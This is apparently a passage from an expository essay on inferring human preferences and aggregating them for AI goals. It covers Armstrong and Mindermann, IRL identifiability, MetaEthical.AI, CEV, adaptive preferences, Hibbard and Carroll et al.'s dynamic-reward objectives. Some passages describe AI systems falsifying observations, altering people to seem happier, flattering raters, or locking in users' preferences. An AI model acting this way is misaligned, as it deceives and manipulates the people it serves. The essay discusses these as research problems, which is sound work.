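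People also draw the wrong conclusions from evidence that they can retrieve. Oesterheld imagines Bob, who knows the local accident rate and how far he drives, which together imply a 0.01 per cent chance that he will die in a car crash next year. Like most people, Bob neglects base rates and thinks he drives better than average, so he puts the chance at 0.0001 per cent. The formula uses the probability that his evidence supports instead of the one he believes, so it underestimates his happiness.

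## Separating what people want from their mistakes

Bob's misjudgement also makes it hard to infer his preferences. Suppose he refuses to pay €50 for a device that would remove his entire risk of dying in a car crash next year. If he acts on the 0.01 per cent chance that his evidence supports, he values his life at less than €500,000. If he acts on the 0.0001 per cent chance that he believes, he could value it at anything up to €50 million. An observer who sees the refusal but doesn't know the belief can't tell which limit applies, and a utilitarian who assumes the lower one may build too few crash barriers.

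Bob makes the same error every time, so watching him refuse a hundred such devices would not average it out. Oesterheld's method of attributing goals assumes that the chooser is approximately rational, so it tends to treat regular mistakes as preferences. Inferring the goals and the mistakes together would be better, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour does not determine which parts of it come from goals and which from mistakes. The paper also argues that favouring simple explanations does not help.

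### Planners and rewards

Their model has a set of states, a finite set of actions, and probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. Adding up the rewards along a history gives that history's utility. A policy π specifies which action a person takes in each state. A planner p maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy if p(R) = π.

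Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This assumption is generous, and it means that further observation can't help. Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy.

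Consider a chess player who loses most of her games. All of the following pairs predict exactly the moves she makes.

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward, with typical human blunders | Positive for winning | She wants to win and plays badly |
| The same planner in reverse | Negative for winning | She wants to lose and is bad at losing |
| Returns her moves whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
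| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | She wants to make exactly these moves and chooses perfectly |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | She hates exactly these moves and always chooses the worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate pairs. Nobody would take them seriously as descriptions of a chess player, but her moves give no reason to reject them.

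A helper who doesn't know which reward function is correct can do a lot of damage. The paper measures this damage by regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. It borrows a theorem about corrupted reward signals, which shows that for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have under any reward function. If the greatest possible regret is 20 points, every policy has a regret of at least 10 under some reward function.

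### Why simplicity does not exclude the degenerate pairs

Results of this kind usually depend on weighting all hypotheses equally, and they disappear once simpler hypotheses get more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. The Solomonoff prior uses the same idea.

Suppose the shortest program for the chess player's policy is 100,000 bits long, and that simple operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, take 50 bits. Any compatible pair then takes at least 99,950 bits, because adding 50 bits to apply its planner to its reward function gives a program for the policy, which can't be shorter than 100,000 bits. The pair in which she wants nothing takes about 100,050 bits, enough for the policy's program and an instruction to return that policy whatever the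 reward is. So no compatible pair can be more than about 100 bits shorter than this one. The same argument applies to the other two degenerate pairs.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few bits, so the hypotheses that she wants to win and that she wants to lose are almost equally simple. A difference of a few bits can still matter under the Solomonoff prior, but which planner-reward pair is shorter depends on the programming language, so a shorter description would be a poor reason to believe that she wants to win.

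These results hold for any language that can express the basic operations briefly. A designer could make a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest name only by already knowing that pair. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, since the planner that ignores its input runs about as fast as the policy itself. Restricting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward alone doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair keeps one of the two trivial. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses one of them in half of the states and another in the rest.

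Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue informally, that sensible pairs are considerably more complex than degenerate ones. If the sensible account of the chess player needed 101,000 bits, the Solomonoff prior would give 2⁹⁵⁰ times as much weight to the account on which she wants nothing. A sensible pair has to quantify every bias. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full record of what people pay doesn't show how much of each price is due to taste. People's judgments of rationality also vary between cultures, between individuals and with the order of questions, so a sensible pair seems to contain information about whoever is judging.

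This is suggestive, but "sensible" has no formal definition, and somebody might still find a short rule that picks out the pairs we would accept. Even without the conjecture, the proved results are a problem, because they show that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest available.

Science always faces rival theories that fit the data, but this matters more when the theories are about preferences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two physical theories that make identical predictions forever. Their relative probability never changes, but that is harmless because either theory works equally well for prediction. Someone who wants to help the chess player, however, would have to do opposite things depending on whether the player wants to win or lose.

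### What behaviour reveals under stronger assumptions

Economists and computer scientists still routinely infer preferences from behaviour by fixing the planner in advance. A common choice is noisy rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often but sometimes err at random. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both disciplines and show that even under this assumption, behaviour does not fully determine the reward.

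Take a world with ten states and three actions in each. The observed choice frequencies contain only 20 independent numbers, because the frequencies in each state add up to 1, but there are 30 rewards to find. More exactly, for any function h of the states, the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

produces the same behaviour as r. Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, p its probability, and β the factor by which the person discounts each further step.

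Suppose a commuter has β = 0.9, and let h be 10 at the office and 0 at home. The new reward adds 9 when she travels to the office, subtracts 1 for each day she stays there, and subtracts 10 when she leaves. If she goes in and stays for good, the discounted changes add up to 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = 0. If she leaves the next day, they add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A commuter who loves arriving and hates leaving would therefore behave like one who doesn't care about either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also states the converse, that if the environment and β are fixed and the person is noisily rational in the standard way, rewards that produce the same behaviour can differ only by a change of this kind.

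The ambiguity matters only when the environment changes. Suppose the railway becomes unreliable and half of her trips leave her at home. The altered reward still adds 9 whenever she sets out, but the expected later deductions fall to 4.5, so she would set out more readily under the altered reward than under the original. A utilitarian deciding whether to close the railway needs to know her preferences in this kind of changed environment.

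Several additional assumptions would let us infer a person's rewards from her behaviour. We can assume the reward of one action in every state, which leaves 20 unknown rewards for the 20 observed numbers. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions. If the person is noisily rational, we can also watch her in two environments that work differently enough, which determines her rewards up to a constant. This second method can't distinguish the pairs in the chess table, because their planners already match what she would do in every environment.

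Small departures from the assumed planner may be tolerable. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if some nearby reward would explain an expert's behaviour, the reward learned from that behaviour carries over to new environments about as well as the behaviour itself does. But this assumes small mistakes, and Bob's estimate was wrong by a factor of 100.

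Limited attention is a different kind of mistake. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines how it affects the pairwise comparisons used to train AI systems. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are η + βΔ, where Δ is how much better the first option would seem than the second after full deliberation, β now measures attention, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for whatever comes first. If η is 0, 62 per cent of people choose the better option both when the difference is large but barely noticed (Δ = 5, β = 0.1) and when it is small but clearly seen (Δ = 0.5, β = 1), so collecting more votes of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

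Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but A's merits are hard to see. A beats B in 52 per cent of votes and A beats C in 52 per cent, while B beats C in 73 per cent. The majority is right in all three comparisons, but the standard statistical model, fitted to equal numbers of each, ranks B first because B wins 60.5 per cent of its votes on average and A only 52 per cent. In a data set on perceptual judgments, Xing found that response times contained information about the size of the difference that the choices alone did not. This is a reason to observe more than choices, although inferring value from response times still requires an assumption about how the two are related.

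Assuming that people are rational doesn't solve the problem either. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) proves that a population of rational choosers could have produced any pattern of choices, if people's options may depend on their preferences. The data would then still limit what those preferences could be, but couldn't show that anyone made a mistake. Beliefs are uncertain too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from what the agent does.

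Stronger assumptions about people's errors give more favourable results. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) gives conditions under which one can infer from choices what share of a population belongs to each of several behavioural types, provided the types choose differently enough. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns how behaviour relates to reward from examples with known rewards, so it can handle people whose mistakes nobody has described in advance. For human values, though, somebody has to supply the known rewards, and that person's view of what counts as a mistake influences the result.

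Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, which suggests that we share assumptions like these. They hope a small set of these assumptions would be enough, with data supplying the rest.

### Looking inside the agent

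They illustrate a possible approach with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may love Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

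Suppose we could read the algorithm in Alice's head. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below one half, she wants Bob. This inference works only if the parts of the algorithm mean what their labels suggest. A brain has no labels, so we would first have to find out which of its states represent the cards.

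In MetaEthical.AI, published as program code in 2019, June Ku tries to specify every step from brains to a moral goal. Her outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, begins with a causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. A causal model describes how each variable depends on others, so it can be used to calculate what would happen if something changed. Ku assumes that this model is complete and that computing power is unlimited.

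The program then looks for the decision algorithm that each brain carries out, expressed in terms of preferences and degrees of belief. Each candidate algorithm needs a translation from brain states into its own states. Translating a brain state and then running the algorithm must give the same decision as letting the brain run according to its causal laws and then translating the result. The program favours candidates that compress the brain's causal behaviour, explain as much of it as possible, and are charitable, meaning that they attribute to the brain coherent probabilities and sensible choices of means to its ends.

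These criteria count against the chess player's degenerate pairs. If her brain represents future positions and compares them, an algorithm that only repeats her moves doesn't explain those states. The reversed planner might match the same states, but charity counts against interpreting her as someone who systematically chooses the worst means to her ends. Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and so is the balance between charity and compression, because brain data can't determine how many blunders we should accept in exchange for a shorter description.

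Next, the algorithm's symbols need meanings. On Ku's account, the simplest symbols refer to the brain's own sensory states, and others refer to the world through descriptions such as "the cause of these sensations". One critic objected that a brain's goals depend on its surroundings. For example, a thermostat's switch might be connected to a heater or to an air conditioner, and you can't tell which by examining only the thermostat. Ku replied that a brain's internal states can still refer to the outside world by describing causes. The critic also noted that a being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict a brain without mentioning beliefs or desires, and asked for whom the decision algorithm is supposed to be the better explanation. This objection is harder to answer, since a compressed explanation is useful mainly to observers with limited resources.

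So far the program has found what people currently want, including preferences that they would reject on reflection. Ku therefore looks for higher-order preferences, which concern what to value and how to decide. A smoker may crave cigarettes but, by her own standards, prefer not to crave them. Ku at first tried to extract such standards and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The final version simulates all possible continuations of a person. It gives a continuation more weight if it is likely, if it better satisfies the person's own higher-order standards, and if its values have not changed for unrelated reasons such as noise, bias or association. A social welfare function then combines the continuations' utility functions into the person's rational values.

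A reader asked how the program can recognise a distortion, since what is a bias in one person may be a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. This definition makes the distinction precise, but it works only if the earlier steps identified those standards correctly.

Finally, the program expresses everyone's rational values in terms of events in the world, so that they all concern the same things. It then applies a social welfare function again to combine these values into one ranking of outcomes.

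When someone doubted that all this could be computed, Ku said that the only uncomputable part she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace. The rest should be computable in principle, though she joked that its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". About 42 per cent of the procedures had an automated test, mostly those with simple test cases, because it is hard to test code written for an infinitely powerful computer. She expected many more bugs in the untested parts but thought they would be fairly minor. The tests can check whether a procedure does what she intended, but not whether the intended procedure finds what people really value, and nobody can run the whole program on a brain to see whether the result looks right.

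A more specific objection is that the output is a ranking of outcomes, which doesn't settle choices between lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes. Suppose society ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst. If their values are 1, 0.6 and 0, the middle outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst, which is worth 0.5. If the values are 1, 0.4 and 0, the gamble is better, although the ranking is the same. Since real acts have uncertain consequences, the choice formula needs these values. Ku accepted the point and said she would probably have to let the utility functions range over lotteries. The objector added that treating two outcomes as the same also changes the compromise between people, because it changes the distances between people's rankings. Ku replied that this initial version takes a division of the world into outcomes as given.

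### Goals defined by a hypothetical reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, had described a less formal version of the same idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box B serves his volition better than giving him box A.

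Longer extrapolations are less certain, and Yudkowsky distinguished three ways they can fail to give clear guidance. The result may be unpredictable because small differences in the process lead to different wishes (spread), it may contradict itself (muddle), or it may be so far from someone's present views that she would struggle to understand it (distance). He proposed that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree sufficiently, and that it should need less agreement to prevent an action than to require one. This is only an outline of a specification, since Yudkowsky did not define the extrapolation mathematically or say how to measure agreement.

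Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to give a definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity, Nick Bostrom's term, means specifying a process that would find the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. Christiano starts with detailed records of one person's brain or behaviour and defines a simulation of that person by the predictions of short programs that fit the records. He then describes, in mathematical terms, a simple environment in which the simulated person has an unlimited computer and as much time as she wants. She can study, run copies of herself and others, and set up institutions to check her reasoning. The utility function she finally writes down is the AI's goal.

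Nobody could run this process, but the goal is mathematically well defined, and an agent can have reasonable beliefs about it without computing it, just as we know that the trillionth prime number is odd without calculating it. For example, an AI could conclude that the simulated person would almost certainly not choose a utility function that rewards torture.

Christiano's definition avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in one respect, because it needs only a prediction of what the person would do, and every pair in the chess table gives the same prediction. The person herself separates her goals from her mistakes. However, Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against relying on people's judgments of their own rationality, because these change with trivial differences in how an issue is presented. The utility function might therefore depend on details of the imaginary environment that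 have nothing to do with what she values.

Ku makes a similar criticism. Simulating the entire person preserves her biases along with her reasoning, and over a very long reflection she could stagnate, go mad or slowly become someone else. Ku prefers to identify and follow the standards people use to reason about values. One commenter preferred Christiano's approach because it assumes less about what morality is. He also worried that many people's moral views depend largely on competition for status, and that some might want to freeze their views against further reflection. Ku considers this a bias that the program should screen out. But someone's wish never to reconsider her faith may be one of her deepest standards, in which case excluding it would replace her values with the programmer's.

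### Can an ideal adviser speak for you?

According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for them. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, but doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton asks what the adviser would want for Lonnie in his actual condition, because a perfectly informed being might have quite different needs.

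The theory works well for Lonnie, who lacks only one fact. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) asks what full information would involve when someone compares whole lives. A written report can't convey what some experiences are like, so the adviser would apparently have to live through each life. But experience changes people, and the order of the lives might affect the verdict. An adviser who remembers other lives also can't experience what it is like to be unaware of them. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives society offers.

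One could let the adviser forget each life before starting the next and recall them all at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone could suddenly take in so many conflicting perspectives and still compare them sensibly. He also suggested that the adviser might see the ordinary person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and might prefer death to returning to it. Railton's distinction between what the adviser wants for himself and what he wants for Lonnie is meant to prevent this, but it doesn't guarantee that such a superior adviser would judge an ordinary life fairly.

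Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) questions the adviser's authority. How a life feels depends on the character of whoever lives it, so an adviser able to appreciate every possible life would need capacities and traits that the actual person lacks. Such an adviser might be a stranger to her, and it is unclear why a stranger's preferences should determine what is good for her. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's and Christiano's proposals, since someone who has thought for a million years in a simulated laboratory may no longer care about what she cared about at the start.

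Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson replied to Sobel in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). They suggested replacing the single adviser with a parliament of versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. No version then has to remember every life. Ku's weighted continuations work similarly, and her penalty for unrelated changes in values partially answers Rosati, because it reduces the influence of versions that no longer resemble the person.

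The parliament needs a voting rule and a way of deciding which versions get seats. If half the versions of a young woman become nuns and half become surgeons, the verdict may depend on how strongly each group's preferences count, so comparing one person's possible selves raises the same difficulty as comparing different people. A more modest reply is to give the adviser only the information relevant to the choice, as Railton's example does. This avoids most of the objections when the choice is between milk and water, but they apply again when someone is choosing between a convent and a medical career, because the relevant information then includes what both lives are like.

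## Preferences that change with the act

A young woman who enters a convent may come to love it, but if she had studied medicine she might have come to love surgery instead. Advice to satisfy her future preferences, idealised or not, doesn't help her choose, because her choice determines which preferences she will have.

Oesterheld's formula has the same problem, because an act that changes people's preferences changes the list of utility functions as well as the outcome. Counting the preferences of every structure that ever exists is one of several possible rules.

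### A forest and a mall

Suppose a town can keep a forest or replace it with a shopping mall. A resident now values the forest at 10 and the mall at 0. If the town keeps the forest, her values will stay the same. If it builds the mall, she will get used to it and come to value the mall at 12 and the forest at 0. Let s(t, a) be the value she gives at time t to the outcome of act a if the town does a.

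| Act | Now, s(0, a) | Later, s(1, a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the forest | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Build the mall | 0 | 12 | 12 |

At least three rules fit the instruction to maximise the satisfaction of her preferences:

- count only her present preferences, V(a) = s(0, a), which favours keeping by 10 to 0;
- count only the later preferences that the act brings about, V(a) = s(1, a), which favours building by 12 to 10;
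- add the two, V(a) = s(0, a) + s(1, a), which favours keeping by 20 to 12.

The result depends on how long "later" lasts. With n later periods, keeping is worth 10 + 10n and building is worth 12n, so building is worth more only when n is greater than 5. The result also depends on how we scale her later utilities against her present ones. If her enthusiasm for the mall counted double, building would be worth more even with one later period, by 24 to 20.

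### Past, present and future selves

Counting only present preferences resembles the present-aim theory, which Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On that theory, it is rational for people to act on the aims they have now. Parfit was writing about what is rational for the person herself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) draws the parallel for a machine that acts on someone's behalf.

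One objection is that people learn. Many boys want to become palaeontologists, and few of us think they wrong their younger selves by later taking another job. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik argues that the boy was predicting what he would enjoy, and that his underlying preference, to do what makes him happy, never changed. This accounts for mistaken predictions, but not for someone who firmly resolved last month to exercise three times a week and has simply stopped caring.

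If the resident's present preferences can outweigh her later ones, it is unclear why her past preferences shouldn't count too. Parfit noted that some desires are conditional on their own persistence, such as a wish to go swimming this afternoon if one still feels like it, but others are not. A young man may want to be a poet at fifty whether or not he will still want it then. Tomasik suggests counting agent-moments, so that a preference weighs more the longer someone holds it. If the resident has valued the forest at 10 for thirty years, and each year counts, she would have to enjoy the mall for more than 150 years for building it to be the better choice. Tomasik concedes that this may be counterintuitive, since it suggests that helping old people might matter more than helping young ones. Oesterheld's formula has the same feature, because it includes past structures and their ratings of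 the whole history.

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist asks how each person we could become would evaluate the world they would live in. Both of the resident's possible later selves approve of their own world, but the self with the mall approves more strongly. Carroll and colleagues object that this approach relies on the later self's judgment, which is questionable if somebody has manipulated her.

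Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) takes a weighted average of the different selves' utilities. With weight w on the present self, the rule is

V(a) = w × s(0, a) + (1 − w) × s(1, a)

Keeping the forest is worth 10 whatever w is, and building is worth 12 × (1 − w), so building is better only if w is below 1/6. The formula is exact, but someone has to choose w. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward, though they worry that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. For example, the resident might agree to try the mall for a year and then replant the forest, but after the year give her new self so much weight that she cancels the replanting. They also doubt that the weights are separate from the utilities, because her present dislike of the mall may already reflect how much she cares about the contented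 shopper she would become.

### Changing the desire instead of the world

Preference utilitarians usually think of satisfying a preference by changing the world. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that one can also change the preference to fit the world, and that the theory as usually stated favors neither method.

Sometimes changing a preference seems right. In Zinke's example, a teenager, Ann, longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve, so her parents might do best to interest her in painting or sport. Later, Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains and her partner Ben wants one by the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so they can't both get what they want unless one of them changes their preference.

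But the method has no natural limit. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone connected to the machine passionately wants it to be even. Parfit describes a milder case in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. You wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and one is always available. If every satisfied desire adds to the total, the drug has improved your life.

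People might have higher-order preferences against such interference, but Zinke replies that the machine could change those first and so violate nothing. This reply assumes that a preference stops counting once the person no longer has it. If present preferences count, connecting someone who objects to the machine today frustrates her preference, whatever she thinks tomorrow. But under the sum rule, her objection subtracts only a fixed amount from the total. Enough years of perfect satisfaction would outweigh it, just as the mall has the higher total from the sixth period on.

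Zinke considers requiring that we satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if that is impossible. This would save the forest and allow Ann's painting lessons. Zinke doubts that preference utilitarians, who value only the satisfaction of preferences, can justify this restriction, because the natural reasons for it concern autonomy, or being the author of one's own desires.

The doubt applies mainly if the theory values the state of having a satisfied preference. Tomasik distinguishes this reading from a second, which values what the preferences of existing beings are about. Under the first reading, it would be good to give everyone the additional preference that 2 + 2 = 4. Under the second reading, doing so would achieve nothing, and the preference adjustment machine would lose its appeal for the same reason. But the second reading also gives Ann's parents no reason to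 change her ambition, except for the sake of other things she or they already want.

Preferences also adapt without any machine. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we take the fox at his word, he loses nothing when someone puts the grapes out of reach. Elster thought this was a serious problem for utilitarianism. He distinguished such unconscious adaptation from deliberately shaping one's own desires. A preference is adaptive if someone values an option less because it has become unavailable.

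The resident may value the forest at 0 only because it is gone. Correcting that number would not change any of the three verdicts, since none of the rules uses her later value for an outcome that didn't happen. Correcting for resignation matters only if her 12 for the mall also partly reflects it. If she would value the mall at 7 in a town where she could still choose the forest, and we use 7 instead of 12, her later preferences favour keeping the forest by 10 to 7.

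Not every adaptive preference is suspect. Donald Bruckner has defended those that people endorse on reflection, and Ann may one day be glad that she took up painting. A complete history records how each preference arose, so a welfare function could in principle discount some preferences on that basis. Its author would have to define which causes are acceptable, and couldn't derive that definition from satisfaction alone.

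### People whose existence depends on the act

An act can also create a person along with her preferences. Suppose a couple will have a child only if the mall gives them jobs, the child's utility will be 9, and we ignore the parents' own preferences. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer distinguishes two ways of treating such a child. On the total view, her utility counts like anyone else's, so building is worth 12 + 9 = 21, more than the 20 for keeping. On the prior-existence view, we count only those who already exist or will exist whatever we do, so building is worth only 12 and keeping is better. Jan Narveson similarly held that utilitarians favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people.

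The prior-existence view is hard to write as a formula. Suppose three acts are equally good for everyone who already exists, but the first leads to no child, the second to a child with utility 2, and the third to the same child with utility 9. On this view, having no child is as good as either alternative, because the child's existence depends on the choice in both comparisons. But the third act is better than the second, because the child exists either way. No welfare function can give the childless history the same number as both of the others while giving those two different numbers. John Broome developed this kind of objection in *Weighing Lives* (2004).

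One could instead count only people who exist under every available act. This gives each act a number, but whenever having no child is an option, the child isn't counted, so it makes no difference whether the child gets 2 or 9. The rule also gives no direct reason against creating a child whose life would be miserable.

Under Christoph Fehige's anti-frustrationism, as Tomasik describes it, we have an obligation to satisfy the preferences that beings have, but none to create satisfied beings. We can model this by scoring a satisfied preference as 0 and a frustrated one as a negative number. Keeping the forest then scores 0, and building scores −10 because it frustrates the resident's present preference. The child's 9 and the later self's 12 add nothing, so the rule treats new people and new desires alike. The drawback is that a child who gets almost everything she wants still lowers the total,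 because of the few things she doesn't get.

The calculation also seems circular, as Tomasik points out, because the value of each choice depends on who will exist, and who will exist depends on which choice has the greatest value. He suggests evaluating each choice by the preferences of those who would exist if we made it. This removes the circularity, but a different group then judges each act, just as a different later self judged the mall and the forest.

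### Present people as judges

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, met the problem when he tried to specify goals for artificial agents. A machine that values its own observations can do well by falsifying them. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. Let o be the record of the agent's actions and observations, q the program that best explains them, and h a history of the program's internal states. The utility of the record is

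u(o) = Σₕ P(h | o, q) × u(o, h)

An agent with this goal should want accurate observations, because false ones would make its model worse. Hibbard supports this claim with two worked examples but gives no general proof.

People are part of the environment too, so the agent might raise its score by altering them. In 2001 Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for human happiness as it appears in faces, voices and body language. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) acknowledges that such a machine might alter people to make them express more happiness. Scoring a predicted future by asking the people in it how satisfied they are has the same fault.

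His solution is to let people as they are now judge the future. The agent simulates a possible future and also simulates each present person, who explores the end of that future through an interactive display and gives it a value between 0 and 1. In simplified notation, the welfare function is

W(h) = (1/|D|) × Σ_d u_d,now(h)

where D is the set of people alive now, |D| is their number, and u_d,now(h) is the average answer of person d's model. Parents or guardians answer for young children. A later version puts each value through a function that rises ever more slowly, so that improvements count for more when they go to the least satisfied.

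Fixing D at the present removes the incentive to create people who are easy to please. It also excludes children who will be born whatever the agent does, whom Singer's prior-existence view includes. Hibbard keeps the dead in the average with a value of 0, because if they were dropped, an agent could raise the average through the deaths of dissatisfied people.

In the forest example, this agent keeps the forest. But Hibbard doesn't want today's values to stay fixed forever, and asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore requires the agent to relearn people's values periodically, whether or not its current utility function favours this. This allows for moral progress, but means no single utility function describes the agent over time. An agent that foresaw the update might try to keep people's values as they are, so that its later goals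 would match its present ones. Carroll and colleagues raise a related difficulty. If the system has already locked in a person's preferences, that person may express the same preferences when it asks again.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues study these rules in a common model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's model, it has states and actions, but it adds cognitive states θ, which include whatever affects a person's evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) specify how an action changes both the world and the person. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

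In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. When normal, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and the conspiracy theories at −100. Once converted, he scores doing nothing at −100 and the theories at 100. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The system can encourage him, but once he lives as a poet he will dislike that life. The table shows what the system should do in Bob's case under each of the eight objectives the paper compares, if he starts out normal.

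| Objective | Preferences that evaluate each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Convert | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at that step without the system | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at that step, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Leave alone | Leave alone |
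| Myopic | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged | One set that the designer selects | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All that he could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The real-time objective is the sum rule. Over two steps, converting Bob scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, but over three steps the scores are 100 and 30. The paper proves that in problems with two reward functions and one irreversible change between them, causing the change is always optimal over a long enough horizon if the best long-run average after the change is higher than any average available without it. The forest example meets this condition, with 12 per period after the change and 10 without it.

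Shortening a system's horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks within a single step, and only a system that looks further ahead accounts for the later loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time resembles optimising the real-time objective, while training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers can resemble optimising the final objective. The final objective rewards a system for winning the rater over by any means, including flattery.

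The initial objective is close to Hibbard's rule without the relearning. It protects normal Bob, but if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and happens to recover, the system converts him back. Derek's case shows that the objective doesn't prevent changes of preference. The system makes him a poet because he wants that now, and keeps him one after he comes to dislike the life.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, first requires "unambiguous desirability", meaning that the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such policies, it selects one that cannot be improved on under one reward function without a lower score under another. This rules out policies that the person would consider harmful at any stage, but often leaves inaction as the only option. The result also depends on what counts as inaction, even when the reward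 values are the same. If the forest stays unless the town acts, the resident's present preferences rule out the mall. If a developer already has permission and will build unless the town acts, the preferences of her later self, who loves the mall, rule out saving the forest.

The paper also argues that no rule can resolve these problems from their mathematical structure alone. In its example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do now but will be glad of once she has energy. The states, probabilities and rewards are identical to those in Bob's case, so any rule that uses only these must treat the two cases alike, although many people would approve of the nudge and condemn the conspiracy theories. A welfare function over complete histories could still separate the cases, because the histories differ in what the system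 did to each person, but it would need more information than who prefers what and when.

Once someone has chosen a rule, changing preferences don't make the problem any harder to define. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule that gives each history a number turns the problem into an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function. Their construction stores the whole past in the current state, so the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

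*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this model and agrees that the right behaviour is underdetermined until someone decides which evolving preferences should count. It aims for practical limits on how AI systems influence their users rather than a theoretical guarantee of neutrality.

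## Adding up preferences across people and time

After deciding whose preferences count, and from which moment, a utilitarian still has to combine the resulting utility functions. Bentham, Edgeworth and Gips all added the utilities, but one could also multiply them or consider only the worst-off person's. The best-known argument for adding comes from the theory of choice under risk.

### Harsanyi's theorem

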